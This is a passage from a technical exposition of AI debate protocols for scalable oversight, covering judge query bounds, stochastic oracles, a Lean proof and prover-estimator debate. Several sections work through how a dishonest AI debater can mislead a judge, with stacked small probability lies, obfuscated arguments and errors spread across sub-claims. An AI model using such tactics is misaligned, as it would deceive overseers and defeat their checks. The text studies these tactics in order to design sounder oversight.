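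The resource bounds are the same as in Theorem 5.3, except that *T* is now the running time of the checking program. Theorem 7.1 gives the honest debater's time as proportional to *T*, without the log *T* factor in Theorem 5.3. But its proof only refers back to Theorem 5.3, so *T* log *T* is the safer figure.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply this version to an AI system that proposes a solution and justifies it at length. The witness is the solution and its justification, and the checking program goes through the justification step by step.

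The theorem assumes that the honest Alice is given the witness, so her time limit covers only defending it. In practice, if a witness exists but Alice can't find one, Bob wins even though her claim is true. A designer should therefore treat a win for Bob as a sign that this witness failed, not as evidence that no witness exists.

### How few bits can the judge read?

*Debate is efficient with your time*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in February 2026, counts the bits that a judge has to read. The debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem is the smallest number of bits, from the input and the debate together, that the judge can read and still always reach the correct verdict when the debater on the correct side plays optimally.

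The main method is again cross-examination. Suppose a circuit with 2²⁰ (about a million) two-input gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads 20 bits to identify that gate, one bit for its output and two for its inputs, for a total of 23. In general, for a circuit with *s* gates, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits.

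A different protocol avoids the long transcript. For a circuit of AND and OR gates, the debaters start at the output and choose at each gate which wire to follow back, until they reach a bit of the input. If Alice says that the output is 0, she chooses at the AND gates, where one 0 input makes the output 0, and Bob chooses at the OR gates, where the output is 0 only if both inputs are 0. The judge reads one bit per choice and one bit of the input. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the judge reads about 1,001 bits instead of 23, but the debaters write about 1,000 bits instead of a million.

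#### Everything that debate can decide

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems a judge can decide by reading *O*(log *n*) bits, meaning at most a constant multiple of log *n*, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by giving the program an advice string of polynomial length that can depend only on the input's length.

A judge needs to read only *O*(log *n*) bits. The proof starts with an ordinary debate in front of a polynomial-time judge. When the debate ends, Alice writes out the judge's computation gate by gate, and Bob names an incorrect gate. A new judge checks only that gate. If the old judge's circuit has *m* gates, the new judge reads log₂ *m* + 3 bits, which is *O*(log *n*) because *m* is polynomial in *n*.

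For the converse, consider a judge who reads *k* bits and chooses each position after seeing the previous bits. Over all possible debates, such a judge can read at most 2ᵏ − 1 different positions, which is polynomial in *n* if *k* is a constant multiple of log *n*. The debaters can skip any round that the judge could never read, by imagining some move for the opponent and continuing from there, which shortens the debate to polynomial length. The advice string can then hold a table of what the judge does in every case.

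The same counting gives a lower bound. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must be able to reach all *n* of them, so *k* must be greater than log₂ *n*. For example, to decide whether a string of a million bits contains an odd number of 1s, the judge has to read at least 20 bits. Reading 23 bits is enough, because a circuit with just under a million gates computes the answer.

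Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the judge needs to query only around 20 bits for a million-bit input, however complex the problem, which is too optimistic as a general rule. If the original judge's circuit has *n*³ gates, the method has the judge query 63 bits for an input of that length, and more for a higher power of *n*. But it would be hard to prove that any particular problem in NP needs many more than 20. A proof that such a problem needs log₂ *n* + 6 bits would imply that its circuits have at least 8*n* gates, while the best lower bound they cite is about 5*n*.

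#### What the count leaves out

The model puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. This matters little for a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, which an honest debater can evaluate in about a million steps, but an honest debater may still need exponential time for a problem in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether *O*(log *n*) bits would be enough if the debaters had limited power.

The model also has no oracle. Every gate follows a known logical rule, so 23 bits do not correspond to 23 human judgements. In the contract example, the single query to a human rater requires the rater to read a whole passage, thousands of bits long.

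The lower bound hardly changes if the judge may toss coins. Even with an error probability of up to 1/3, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits when the answer depends on the whole input. This is consistent with the earlier result that a judge can decide every problem in PSPACE by reading a constant number of bits. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995), which proves that result, lets the judge read the whole input and counts only the bits read from the debate.

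A debate can also reduce the memory a judge needs, rather than the amount the judge reads. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) shows that a judge whose memory does not grow with the input can decide every problem in P. The debate simulates a machine with several heads that read the input. At each step, Alice reports what every head reads, while the judge secretly follows one head. To defend a false claim against an honest Bob, Alice has to misreport a reading in every run of the simulation. With four heads, the judge catches her with probability greater than 1/8 in each run. If the judge misses the lie, Bob concedes that run and the next one begins. After 35 runs, Alice's chance of winning is below 1%. The judge still has to read the whole debate, so this would save a human judge little time.

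### The argument must exist in full

The polynomial-time guarantees require a complete argument for the answer, of polynomial length, that people could check step by step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their theorems cover computations that a human could have verified by reading the entire transcript. Debate spares people that reading, but the debaters still have to do all the work. If a contract has a million passages, Alice and Bob must each predict a million human verdicts so that a rater needs to give only one.

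Some correct answers may have no such argument. For example, a model trained on many lawsuits might recognise that a clause will lead to a dispute without being able to explain why. The judge could check any multiplication in the transcript of the model's arithmetic, but this would show only that the model produced the prediction, not that the prediction is right.

In other cases, an argument exists but is too long to write out. Debaters with unlimited computing power can still use the halving debate, which never needs the full transcript. When their power is limited, a dishonest debater may construct in polynomial time an argument that the honest debater would need exponential time to refute. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether an intermediate model could give the honest debater an efficient strategy without a full transcript that people could check.

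## Allowing for judges whose answers vary

The whole-transcript protocol works because Alice, Bob and the judge all get the same answer when they ask the oracle the same question. People are less consistent. Ten lawyers asked whether a clause is clear may disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this as if each question went to a person picked at random. The oracle is then stochastic, and each question *z* has a probability ℙ[𝒪(*z*) = 1] of getting a yes. Developers already treat human ratings this way when they train language models on people's preferences between responses. The model does not distinguish disagreement from ignorance, so a probability of 1/2 may mean that people are firmly divided or that nobody knows the answer.

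The program *M* may now give different outputs on different runs, so the definition of a correct answer has to change. *M* decides *L* if it outputs 1 with probability above 2/3 whenever *x* ∈ *L*, and with probability below 1/3 whenever *x* ∉ *L*.

### Why the earlier proof fails

A stochastic oracle lets Alice reach a wrong output without writing any bit that breaks its rule, which is impossible with a deterministic oracle. Suppose a contract has 20 borderline passages, each of which half of all reviewers would approve. *M* asks one reviewer about each passage and outputs 1 if all 20 approve, which happens about once in a million runs. Alice can write down 20 approvals, and Bob has no step to challenge, because a reviewer could have approved any one of the passages.

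So Alice must state the probability of a yes at each step instead of choosing the answer, and a coin flip weighted by that probability picks the bit. But she can still lie about the probabilities, and many small lies can add up. Suppose *M* asks 1,000 questions to which everyone answers no, and outputs 1 if the number of yeses is odd. The correct probability of a 1 is zero, but it rises to 43% if Alice states a 0.1% chance of a yes for every question.

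Detecting a lie this small takes roughly *T*² answers, because that is how many are needed to measure a probability near 1/2 to within 1/*T*. For *T* = 1,000, checking one step would take about a million answers, although the judge could run the whole program with 1,000.

### The Lipschitz condition

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit their theorem to computations that small lies can't change much. In their Definition 6.1, *M* is *K*-Lipschitz at the oracle 𝒪 if, for every other oracle 𝒪′,

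sup_*x* |ℙ[*M*^𝒪(*x*) = 1] − ℙ[*M*^𝒪′(*x*) = 1]| < *K* · sup_*z* |ℙ[𝒪(*z*) = 1] − ℙ[𝒪′(*z*) = 1]|.

Here "sup" means the largest difference over all inputs *x* or all questions *z*. If *K* is 5 and no question's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability that *M* outputs 1 changes by less than five points.

*K* never needs to be much larger than the number of questions, because if each of *T* answers changes with probability at most *δ*, the chance that any of them changes is at most *Tδ*. *K* can often be far smaller. When *M* has a fixed list of questions and the changes are small, *K* is at most the expected number of answers that would reverse the output if flipped one at a time.

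| What *M* does with *T* questions | Approximate *K* |
|---|---|
| Picks one question at random and outputs the answer | 1 |
| Takes a majority vote, when at least 60% of people agree on every question in the same direction | At most 10 |
| Takes a majority vote that may be close | 0.8√*T* |
| Outputs 1 if every answer is yes, when everyone would say yes | *T* |
| Outputs 1 if the number of yeses is odd, when everyone would say no | *T* |

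The first program outputs 1 with a probability equal to the average over all the questions, so a small error in each probability causes only a small error in the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this average with the odd-or-even program, which computes an XOR. They argue that asking for the XOR of a population's answers is almost meaningless, since an error about one person can reverse it.

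The fourth program is harder to dismiss, because it checks a contract the way the earlier sections described. If a contract is sound only when all of its million passages are sound, *K* is about a million, and the theorem for stochastic oracles does not reduce the judge's work.

The Lipschitz condition is looser than the robustness that Chen and colleagues require for a single prover. Suppose the oracle is deterministic and *M* is *ε*-robust, so that its output changes only if more than a fraction *ε* of the answers change. If each answer changes with probability at most *δ*, the expected fraction of changed answers is at most *δ*. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the fraction exceeds *ε* is at most *δ*/*ε*, so *K* is at most about 1/*ε*. But a small *K* does not imply robustness. A program that makes a million queries but uses only the first answer has a *K* of about 1, yet a false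 first answer can reverse its output.

### The protocol

Theorem 6.2 applies to any *K*-Lipschitz program. The protocol sets *d* = ⌈150*K*⌉, which is 150*K* rounded up to a whole number, and uses 1/*d* as the scale for how large a lie can be. For each step *t*, the debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice states p̂ₜ, which should be the probability that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits.
2. Each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1, which should be random. A separate copy of each debater picks the number without seeing the other one.
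3. The debaters add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum. If the result is at most p̂ₜ, the next bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. Bob may stop the debate. An honest Bob does so if p̂ₜ differs from his own estimate by at least 1/(2*d*).
5. If Bob stops the debate, the judge puts the disputed question to the oracle *r* = 192*d*² ln 100 times. Bob wins if the share of yeses differs from p̂ₜ by at least 1/(4*d*). Otherwise Alice wins.

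If Bob never stops the debate, Alice wins if the last bit is 1 and loses otherwise. If he disputes a step that involves no oracle query, the judge carries out the step instead of asking anyone.

#### A meta-analysis on caffeine

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes a plan:

- Search for studies on the subject.
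- Drop any study with a clear methodological flaw.
- Keep only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks.
- Combine the results statistically and look for reasons why the studies differ.

The plan is the program *M*. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgement, so *M* queries the oracle at that step.

Suppose Alice says that 3/4 of people would find a clear flaw in a certain study. The random numbers are 0.62 and 0.81, which add up to 1.43, and dropping the whole-number part leaves 0.43. This is below 0.75, so the bit is 1 and Alice drops the study. Over many random draws, she would keep it a quarter of the time. The debate therefore carries out the plan as if one randomly chosen person had assessed each study.

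If Bob thinks that only 40% of people would find a flaw, he stops the debate, and the question goes to human raters. Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to the 75% she predicted. She can therefore lose even if most raters agree with her about the study, for example if 95% of them find a flaw.

Alice can write the plan instead of the researcher. In Theorem 7.2, her witness consists of a plan and a justification for it. *M* checks that each step of the plan is justified, then carries out the plan. The thresholds and resource bounds are the same as in Theorem 6.2.

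#### Why one honest debater makes the coin fair

Suppose Bob's number is truly random and Alice's is 0.9. Adding 0.9 and dropping the whole-number part moves every value of Bob's number around a circle by the same distance. All values were equally likely before the shift, so they are equally likely after it. The same holds for any other number Alice might choose, and for an honest Alice facing a dishonest Bob. The bit is therefore 1 with probability exactly p̂ₜ if at least one debater is honest.

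Cross-examination matters here because it keeps each debater's number secret from the other. If Alice saw that Bob's number was 0.35, she could choose 0.70. The two numbers would then sum to 0.05 modulo 1, making the bit 1 whenever p̂ₜ is at least 0.05.

In the published rules, Bob sees the bit before he decides whether to stop the debate, so a dishonest Bob could wait for an unfavourable bit and then stop. This doesn't help him against an honest Alice, because the judge tests only the probability she stated, and she almost always passes.

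### Completeness: an honest Alice wins at least 3/5 of the time

A stochastic oracle returns only a single answer per query, so Alice has to estimate the probability of a yes. She does this by querying the oracle 192*d*² ln(100*T*) times, which in practice means predicting what people would say. A Chernoff bound, which limits how likely a sample average is to stray far from the true probability, puts the chance that her estimate is off by more than 1/(8*d*) below 1/(50*T*). The judge takes fewer samples, and the chance of an error that large is below 1/50.

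If both estimates are this accurate, they differ by less than 1/(4*d*), and Alice passes the judge's test. So if Alice has a good estimate and Bob stops the debate, she wins with probability above 49/50.

The rest of the proof works backwards from the last step. It uses a program *M*′ that runs like *M* but changes a final 1 to a 0 with probability 1/50. *M*′ therefore outputs 1 with probability at most 49/50, so stopping the debate can't reduce Alice's chance of winning below the chance that *M*′ outputs 1.

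The induction shows that if all of Alice's estimates so far have been good and Bob hasn't stopped the debate, her chance of winning is at least

ℙ[*M*′ outputs 1 from this point] · (1 − 1/(50*T*))^(steps left).

The bound holds after the last step, because Alice wins if the last bit is 1. Suppose it holds after step *t*. At step *t*, Alice's estimate is good with probability at least 1 − 1/(50*T*), which accounts for one more factor in the bound. The coin then gives a 1 with probability exactly p̂ₜ. If Bob lets the debate continue, the bound after step *t* applies, and if he stops it, Alice does at least as well. Averaging over the two possible bits gives the same result as running *M*′ with an oracle that returns yes at step *t* with probability p̂ₜ. So the bound also holds before step *t*.

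At the start of the debate, *M*′ is therefore running with an oracle 𝒪′ whose probabilities differ from the true ones by less than 1/*d*. The Lipschitz condition limits the effect on *M*'s output to less than *K*/*d*, which is at most 1/150. Since the claim is true, *M* outputs 1 with probability above 2/3 under the true oracle. One factor of 49/50 comes from the change to *M*′. The other covers bad estimates, because (1 − 1/(50*T*))^*T* is at least 49/50. Alice's chance of winning is at least

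(2/3 − 1/150)(49/50)² ≈ 0.634,

which is more than 3/5.

### Soundness: a dishonest Alice wins at most 2/5 of the time

Now suppose the claim is false and Bob is honest. He estimates each probability himself, using as many samples as an honest Alice would. At each step, Alice chooses how far p̂ₜ is from the true probability. The table shows her options, with the limits for *K* = 1 in percentage points.

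| Size of the lie | For *K* = 1 | What Bob does | What Alice gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible, below 3/(8*d*) | Below 0.25 points | Almost never stops the debate | A slightly better chance at the coin flip |
| Medium, from 3/(8*d*) up to 3/(4*d*) | 0.25 to 0.5 points | May or may not stop it | The same if he lets it pass. If he stops it, she wins less than 1/50 of the time |
| Large, 3/(4*d*) or more | 0.5 points or more | Almost always stops it | She wins less than 1/25 of the time |

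Bob can't reliably tell whether a medium lie is large enough to challenge, but either choice works. If he challenges it, the judge very probably exposes it. If he doesn't, the lie is still smaller than 1/*d*, so the Lipschitz condition covers it along with the negligible lies.

The proof again works backwards, this time with a program *M*′ that changes a final 0 to a 1 with probability 1/25. From any point in the debate, *M*′ outputs 1 with probability at least 1/25, so Alice can't do better by telling a large lie than the bound already allows. Four terms add up to her maximum chance of winning:

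- 1/3 is the most that *M* itself can contribute when the claim is false.
- 1/150 covers all the lies that Bob lets pass.
- 1/25 comes from the change to *M*′.
- 1/50 covers Bob's own mistakes, with 1/(50*T*) for each of the *T* steps.

In total, 1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5. Unlimited computing power doesn't help Alice, because the proof holds for any p̂ₜ she chooses.

### Questions that *M* asks more than once

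Definition 6.1, as printed, leaves a gap that affects the calculation of *K*. The altered oracle 𝒪′ has one probability for each query, but Alice can state a different probability each time *M* makes that query.

Suppose *M* asks the same question two million times, and people are evenly split on it. *M* outputs 1 if the first million answers contain at least 500 more yeses than the second million. This happens about 24% of the time, so the claim that *M* outputs 1 is false. Changing the probability of a yes affects both halves equally, so *M* meets the printed condition with *K* = 1, and *d* is 150.

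Alice overstates the probability by 1/600 throughout the first half and understates it by as much throughout the second. Each lie is negligible by the protocol's standard, so Bob almost never stops her. But together the lies give the first half an average lead of about 3,300 yeses, so she wins nearly every debate.

The proof fails here because no single altered oracle matches all of her lies. The same problem can arise without repeated questions if her lies depend on earlier bits that the question leaves out. Including the full record of earlier bits in every question fixes both problems, because each step of each possible run then has its own probability. A designer should therefore calculate *K* as if the error could differ at every step and depend on everything before it. Calculated this way, *K* is more than 1,000 for the program in this example, so the theorem no longer guarantees that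 the protocol works with *d* = 150.

### The hidden constant

In Theorem 6.2, an honest debater's time is proportional to *K*²*T* log *T*, the judge's time to *K*² + *l* log *T*, and the number of judge queries to *K*². For a constant *K*, the number of human answers doesn't grow with the length of the computation.

The constant is very large. With *K* = 1 and *d* = 150, a disputed step takes

192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 19.9 million

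answers from the oracle. With *K* = 10 it takes about 2 billion. A debate that Bob doesn't stop takes none, but repeating the debate to reduce the error multiplies the worst case again.

A judge who ran *M* directly would need at most *T* answers, so debate reduces human work for long computations only if *K* grows more slowly than √*T*. The majority vote that may be close narrowly fails this condition. With the published constants, debate with *K* = 1 saves human work only if *M* requires answers to more than about 20 million questions, so the caffeine study would have to cover an unrealistically large number of trials.

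Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose these numbers to make the proof simple and did not try to minimise them. For *K* = 1, replacing the Chernoff bound they use with Hoeffding's inequality, which is tighter, reduces the number of answers from 19.9 million to 3.3 million. Setting *d* to 20*K* instead of 150*K* then reduces it to about 59,000. The same proof still works, with completeness 0.59 and soundness 0.44.

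Even 59,000 answers are far too many if each comes from an expert who has read a scientific paper. A panel of 100 experts would estimate a true share of 75% with a standard error of about four percentage points, so it could expose Alice if she stated 95%, but not if she stated 78%.

The debaters also have to do a lot of computation. For a million steps with *K* = 1, the published constants require about 80 million predicted answers per step. A language model that could state the probability directly would not need to sample, but its estimate would have to be accurate to within 1/1,200, or less than a tenth of a percentage point. If an honest Alice's estimates are often worse than that, the proof's guarantee no longer holds against a Bob who stops the debate at her least accurate estimate.

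#### When most people agree

The judge needs far fewer human answers if every question has a clear majority answer. Defining the oracle's answer as the majority answer makes the oracle deterministic. The debaters can then use the whole-transcript protocol, and the judge puts the one disputed question to a small panel. If 90% of people agree on each question, the majority of a panel of 15 is wrong about once in 30,000 times. The contract with a million passages then needs 15 human answers, even though its *K* is far too large for Theorem 6.2.

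Using a panel doesn't work for questions that split people almost evenly, because the panel can't reliably identify the majority answer and the debaters may not be able to predict it. The protocol in Theorem 6.2 can handle such questions, but neither protocol protects against errors that most people share.

### The computer-checked proof

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalised Theorem 6.2 in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, calls the theorem fairly simple. The code for the protocol is short. At each step, Alice receives the earlier bits and returns a probability. Bob receives the same bits and her probability, and accepts or rejects it. If he accepts, the program draws the next bit with that probability. If he rejects, the judge, named Vera in the code, decides the debate.

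Because every party receives the whole record at each step, the code already has the information needed to tell repeated questions apart.

The computer checked that an honest debater on either side wins with probability at least 3/5. To see exactly what it verified, a reader can start with two files. According to the project's page on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, `Debate/Protocol.lean` defines the protocol and its correctness, and `Debate/Correct.lean` contains the final theorems.

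The formal version differs from the published one in several ways:

- The random bit comes from an outside source. The computer therefore did not check the method of adding two numbers, or the cross-examination that keeps them secret.
- Bob decides whether to stop before he sees the bit.
- The constants are different.
- The Lipschitz condition is slightly easier to meet, because it fixes everything except the altered oracle. This makes the theorem slightly stronger.
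- Oracle queries are the only cost that counts as time. The code has no bound on memory and does not cover the judge's reading time.

Irving wrote each party's strategy as a computation that can query the oracle but can't see inside it, so that the queries could be counted. Each party has its own label for the same oracle, which lets the code count each party's queries separately. The counts are in `Debate/Cost.lean`. Irving expects later work to use several different oracles, for example to represent rules of thumb that a machine has learned but people haven't.

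The newer debate protocols don't yet build on this result. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* and Li and colleagues both return to a deterministic oracle, so their guarantees don't cover a judge whose answers vary.

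## When the honest debater cannot find the false step

The whole-transcript protocol keeps Bob's work small because Alice writes out her entire argument and he can recompute it. If the argument is too long to write out, the debaters have to go back to splitting claims into sub-claims, and Bob has to choose a false one in every round. He can always do this with unlimited computing power, but with limited power he may be certain that one of Alice's sub-claims is false without being able to tell which.

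### A number with hidden factors

A person can know that a number has factors without knowing any of them. If 91 were prime, then by Fermat's little theorem, 2⁹⁰ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. The remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but this calculation doesn't show that 91 = 7 × 13. The Miller–Rabin test refines the same idea and quickly detects composite numbers with hundreds of digits.

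Finding the factors is much harder. *New RSA number factored* (2026) reports that Eric Lu factored a 260-digit product of two large primes, but in practice RSA encryption uses much longer numbers and relies on nobody being able to factor them.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters run the Miller–Rabin test, so both know that she is wrong. A composite number always has a factor no larger than its square root, so Alice splits her claim in two. She says that there is no factor in the lower half of the range up to the square root and none in the upper half, and exactly one of these sub-claims is false.

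Bob can't tell which. If he could choose correctly every time, about 1,000 rounds of halving would lead him to the factor, which would give him a fast method of factoring. If he guesses, he succeeds about once in 10³⁰⁰ debates. When he fails, the debate ends at a number that doesn't divide Alice's, the judge confirms this with one division, and Alice wins without needing to know the factors herself.

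This is an obfuscated argument. The surviving-falsehood proof is still correct, but its honest strategy is no longer one that Bob can carry out.

Bob can avoid the problem in this example. The transcript of the Miller–Rabin test is short, so the debaters could use the whole-transcript protocol to argue about that instead. The problem is more serious when the correct side has no argument short enough to write out.

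### How the problem arose in human debates

In their physics debates at OpenAI, Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Early, unstructured debates failed even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

The team therefore had debaters support their positions in each round with two to four short claims and object to each other's claims. The next round was about one of those objections. Cross-examination dealt with many of the ambiguous arguments. But the rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. Dishonest debaters could exploit this by making an argument too large or confusing for either side to understand.

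One debate was about whether water would squirt equally far from two pipes. Barnes played both sides. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt water further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but she couldn't say where the mistake was.

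A judge could have compared the whole perpetual motion argument with the whole Bernoulli argument. The team wanted to avoid this because comparing two large arguments gets harder when the judge doesn't know the subject, while checking one small claim may not get harder.

By the end of 2020, the team had built obfuscated arguments for several physics questions and believed it could do so for all the questions it was using. It had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. The debates are therefore good evidence that people can construct such arguments in ordinary language, but weaker evidence about how often a capable opponent would fail to find the error.

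### Hiding an error by spreading it out

Barnes and colleagues also describe a counting problem in which rough estimates help the dishonest side. Suppose the debaters can count something exactly in ranges of up to 1,000 numbers, but can only estimate the count in longer ranges. They happen to know the exact total for one range of 1,024,000 numbers. Alice claims a total that is eight too high.

When Alice splits the range in half, she raises her estimates for both halves by about the same amount, so that they add up to her claim. Her figure for each half is then about four too high. Bob's own estimates aren't accurate enough to reveal an error that small, so he has to pick a half at random. After three rounds the excess is about one, and from then on Alice can often put it in the half that Bob doesn't pick.

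Ten rounds of guessing lead Bob to one of 1,024 ranges of 1,000 numbers, and at most about eight of those ranges contain an error. Although he knew from the start that the total was wrong, he has a less than 1% chance of reaching a range with an error in it.

A method from formal logic works for almost any false claim *F*. Alice picks an unrelated statement *A* that both debaters think is about 50% likely to be true, and defends *F* with two sub-claims:

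- *A* is true.
- If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Together they imply *F*. If *A* is true, the second sub-claim is false, and if *A* is false, the first one is. So exactly one is false, but Bob can't say which without finding out whether *A* is true.

Alice can split each sub-claim again. To defend *A*, she picks another uncertain statement *B* and makes two claims. The first is that *B* implies *A*. The second is that if *B* implies *A*, then *A* is true. If *A* is false, exactly one of these claims is false, the first if *B* is true and the second if *B* is false. After ten levels she has 1,024 statements. Exactly one is false, and as far as either debater knows, each is equally likely to be the false one.

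### Why not reject such arguments?

If Bob could refute Alice's argument just by telling the judge that it contains an error somewhere, a dishonest Bob could defeat every long honest argument the same way. The judge would see much the same debate whether or not the argument contained an error: a complicated argument, an opponent who says it is flawed, and a few steps that turn out to be correct when someone checks them.

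The logic example looks contrived, and a judge might learn to reject arguments of that kind, but the physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones. Honest arguments can also be long, and one error can ruin them. The judge also can't require debaters to give the reasoning that actually convinced them, because an expert may trust a shortcut from years of experience but has to replace it with a long chain of simpler steps to explain it to a layperson.

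The team concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if picking sub-claims at random would have a reasonable chance of exposing an error. The argument must either be small or be robust enough that it is wrong only if many of its parts are wrong. Debaters limited to polynomial time could then establish only answers in the complexity class MA, a version of NP in which the judge can use randomness, instead of everything in PSPACE.

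### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a different protocol in 2025 and revised it in July 2026. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true, so he no longer has to find the false one. Alice, the prover, has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong.

The protocol uses a fixed rule for combining sub-claims, such as "the claim is true if most of the sub-claims are". It also uses a number *ρ*, which limits how strongly the conclusion may react to small errors in the sub-claims. If the debate lasts *d* rounds, it proceeds as follows:

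1. Alice says whether the main claim is true or false. Bob gives the probability that it is true.
2. A trusted random draw produces "true" with Bob's probability. If the result matches Alice's answer, she receives 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1).
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into *q* sub-claims.
4. Bob gives a joint probability distribution for the sub-claims, meaning a probability for every possible combination of true and false.
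5. A random draw from this distribution determines which sub-claims count as true, and the fixed rule turns these into a conclusion, 1 for true and 0 for false. Alice's reward depends on the difference between this conclusion and Bob's earlier probability. She gains if she named the right direction, loses if she named the wrong one, and receives nothing if she said "about right".
6. Alice picks one sub-claim. It becomes the current claim, together with the probability that Bob's distribution gives it, and the debaters return to step 3.

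After *d* splits, Alice again says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and a human judges the last sub-claim. Alice's reward is now the difference between the human's answer and Bob's probability, counted as a gain or a loss in the same way, and Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's. As in cross-examination, a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the piece of the argument that the human judges.

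The amounts at stake grow by a factor of *ρ* each time. With *ρ* = 4 and three splits, the opening reward is 1/256, and the later differences are multiplied by 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

#### When Alice is honest

If the main claim is true and both debaters are honest, Bob gives it a probability of 100%, Alice receives 1/256, and all the later differences are zero. A dishonest Bob might try to reduce her reward by giving the main claim only 36%. He then also has to lower his probabilities for the sub-claims to avoid an obvious inconsistency, and in this example he lowers them as gradually as *ρ* = 4 allows.

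| Stage | Multiplier | Bob's probability for the current claim | Compared with | Alice's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1/256 | 36% | Alice's answer, "true" | 0.0014 |
| First split | 1/64 | 36% | 36%, implied by his new probabilities | 0 |
| Second split | 1/16 | 84% | 84%, implied in the same way | 0 |
| Third split | 1/4 | 96% | 96%, implied in the same way | 0 |
| Human answer | 1 | 99% | Yes | 0.0100 |

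Bob's error starts at 64 percentage points and shrinks to 16, 4 and then 1. His lie gains him 0.0025 at the opening but loses him 0.01 at the end. Telling the truth sooner wouldn't help, because correct probabilities for the sub-claims at the first split would imply 100% instead of 36%, and Alice would earn 0.64/64, which is also 0.01.

This works because the splits are stable. A split is *ρ*-stable if errors of at most *δ* in the sub-claims' probabilities lead to an error of at most *ρδ* in the conclusion's probability. Bob's error can therefore shrink by at most a factor of *ρ* in each split, while the multiplier grows by the same factor, so he always loses at least *ρ* times as much from the lie as he gains. This stability is equivalent to a limit on fractional block sensitivity.

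### Probabilities that Alice cannot improve on

Now suppose Alice's main claim is false. She supports it with ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0% and says that each sub-claim is equally likely to be the false one. His probabilities are consistent because one false sub-claim is enough to make the main claim false.

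Each sub-claim then has a 90% chance of being true. Suppose Alice picks one and says Bob's probability is too low. She gains 0.1 if the sub-claim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. The same is true if she says his probability is too high.

Bob can treat the 600-digit number in the same way. He knows that it is composite, so he gives the main claim a probability of 0% and says that exactly one of the two halves of the range contains a factor. He doesn't need to find the factor, as long as Alice has no better idea of where it is.

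If Alice knew which sub-claim was false, she could pick a true one and gain 0.1 every time. Bob's probabilities therefore have to reflect everything Alice could use against him. She must be unable to distinguish them from the truth, though they can differ from it on individual questions.

To make this precise, let *g*(*x*) be the correct answers to the sub-claims in situation *x*, and let *h*(*x*) be Bob's distribution over possible answers. A test *f* takes the situation, a set of answers *z* and Bob's distribution, and outputs a number between −1 and 1. Bob's distribution is indistinguishable from the truth, up to an error *δ*, if every test in a certain family satisfies

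|𝔼[*f*(*x*, *g*(*x*), *h*(*x*))] − 𝔼[*f*(*x*, *z*, *h*(*x*))]| ≤ *δ*,

where *z* is drawn from *h*(*x*) and both averages are over situations *x*. The family contains the small circuits that can consult Alice's strategy a few times. Her reward in each round is itself such a test, so if no test can tell Bob's probabilities from the truth, she can earn very little by claiming that they are wrong.

#### Building Bob's strategy

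The proof constructs Bob's distribution step by step:

1. Start with any distribution.
2. Look for a test that distinguishes it from the truth by more than *δ*.
3. If there is one, shift the probabilities slightly in the direction that makes this test less successful, and return to step 2.
4. If there is none, stop.

This is a form of gradient descent, the method of small corrections used to train neural networks. A standard theorem shows that it stops after at most a constant times 2^*q*/*δ*² corrections, because there are 2^*q* possible combinations of answers. Bob's finished strategy contains the successful tests and applies the corrections in order, so its size depends on the number of corrections.

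Nobody could run this construction in practice, because checking whether a test distinguishes Bob's probabilities from the truth requires the correct answers, which may take exponential time to find. The proof shows only that a reasonably small strategy exists for Bob, and training would have to find one.

Bob must also be able to run Alice's strategy, because the tests use it. This is plausible if both debaters are copies of the same model. If Alice is a stronger model whose reasoning Bob can't reproduce, the theorem doesn't apply.

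### Theorem 6.1

The revised theorem applies to questions drawn from a distribution *μ*. Let 𝒜 be the set of strategies available to Alice, such as all models of a certain size. Let *V* be her total reward, *n* the length of the question and *η* any positive number.

- Completeness: suppose that on at least a fraction 1 − *γ* of questions, the splits are *ρ*-stable, and that on at least a fraction 1 − *γ*, one strategy in 𝒜 can answer the question and every sub-claim correctly. Then 𝒜 contains an honest strategy that earns 𝔼[*V*] ≥ 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on at least a fraction 1 − 2*γ* of questions, against every Bob, however powerful.
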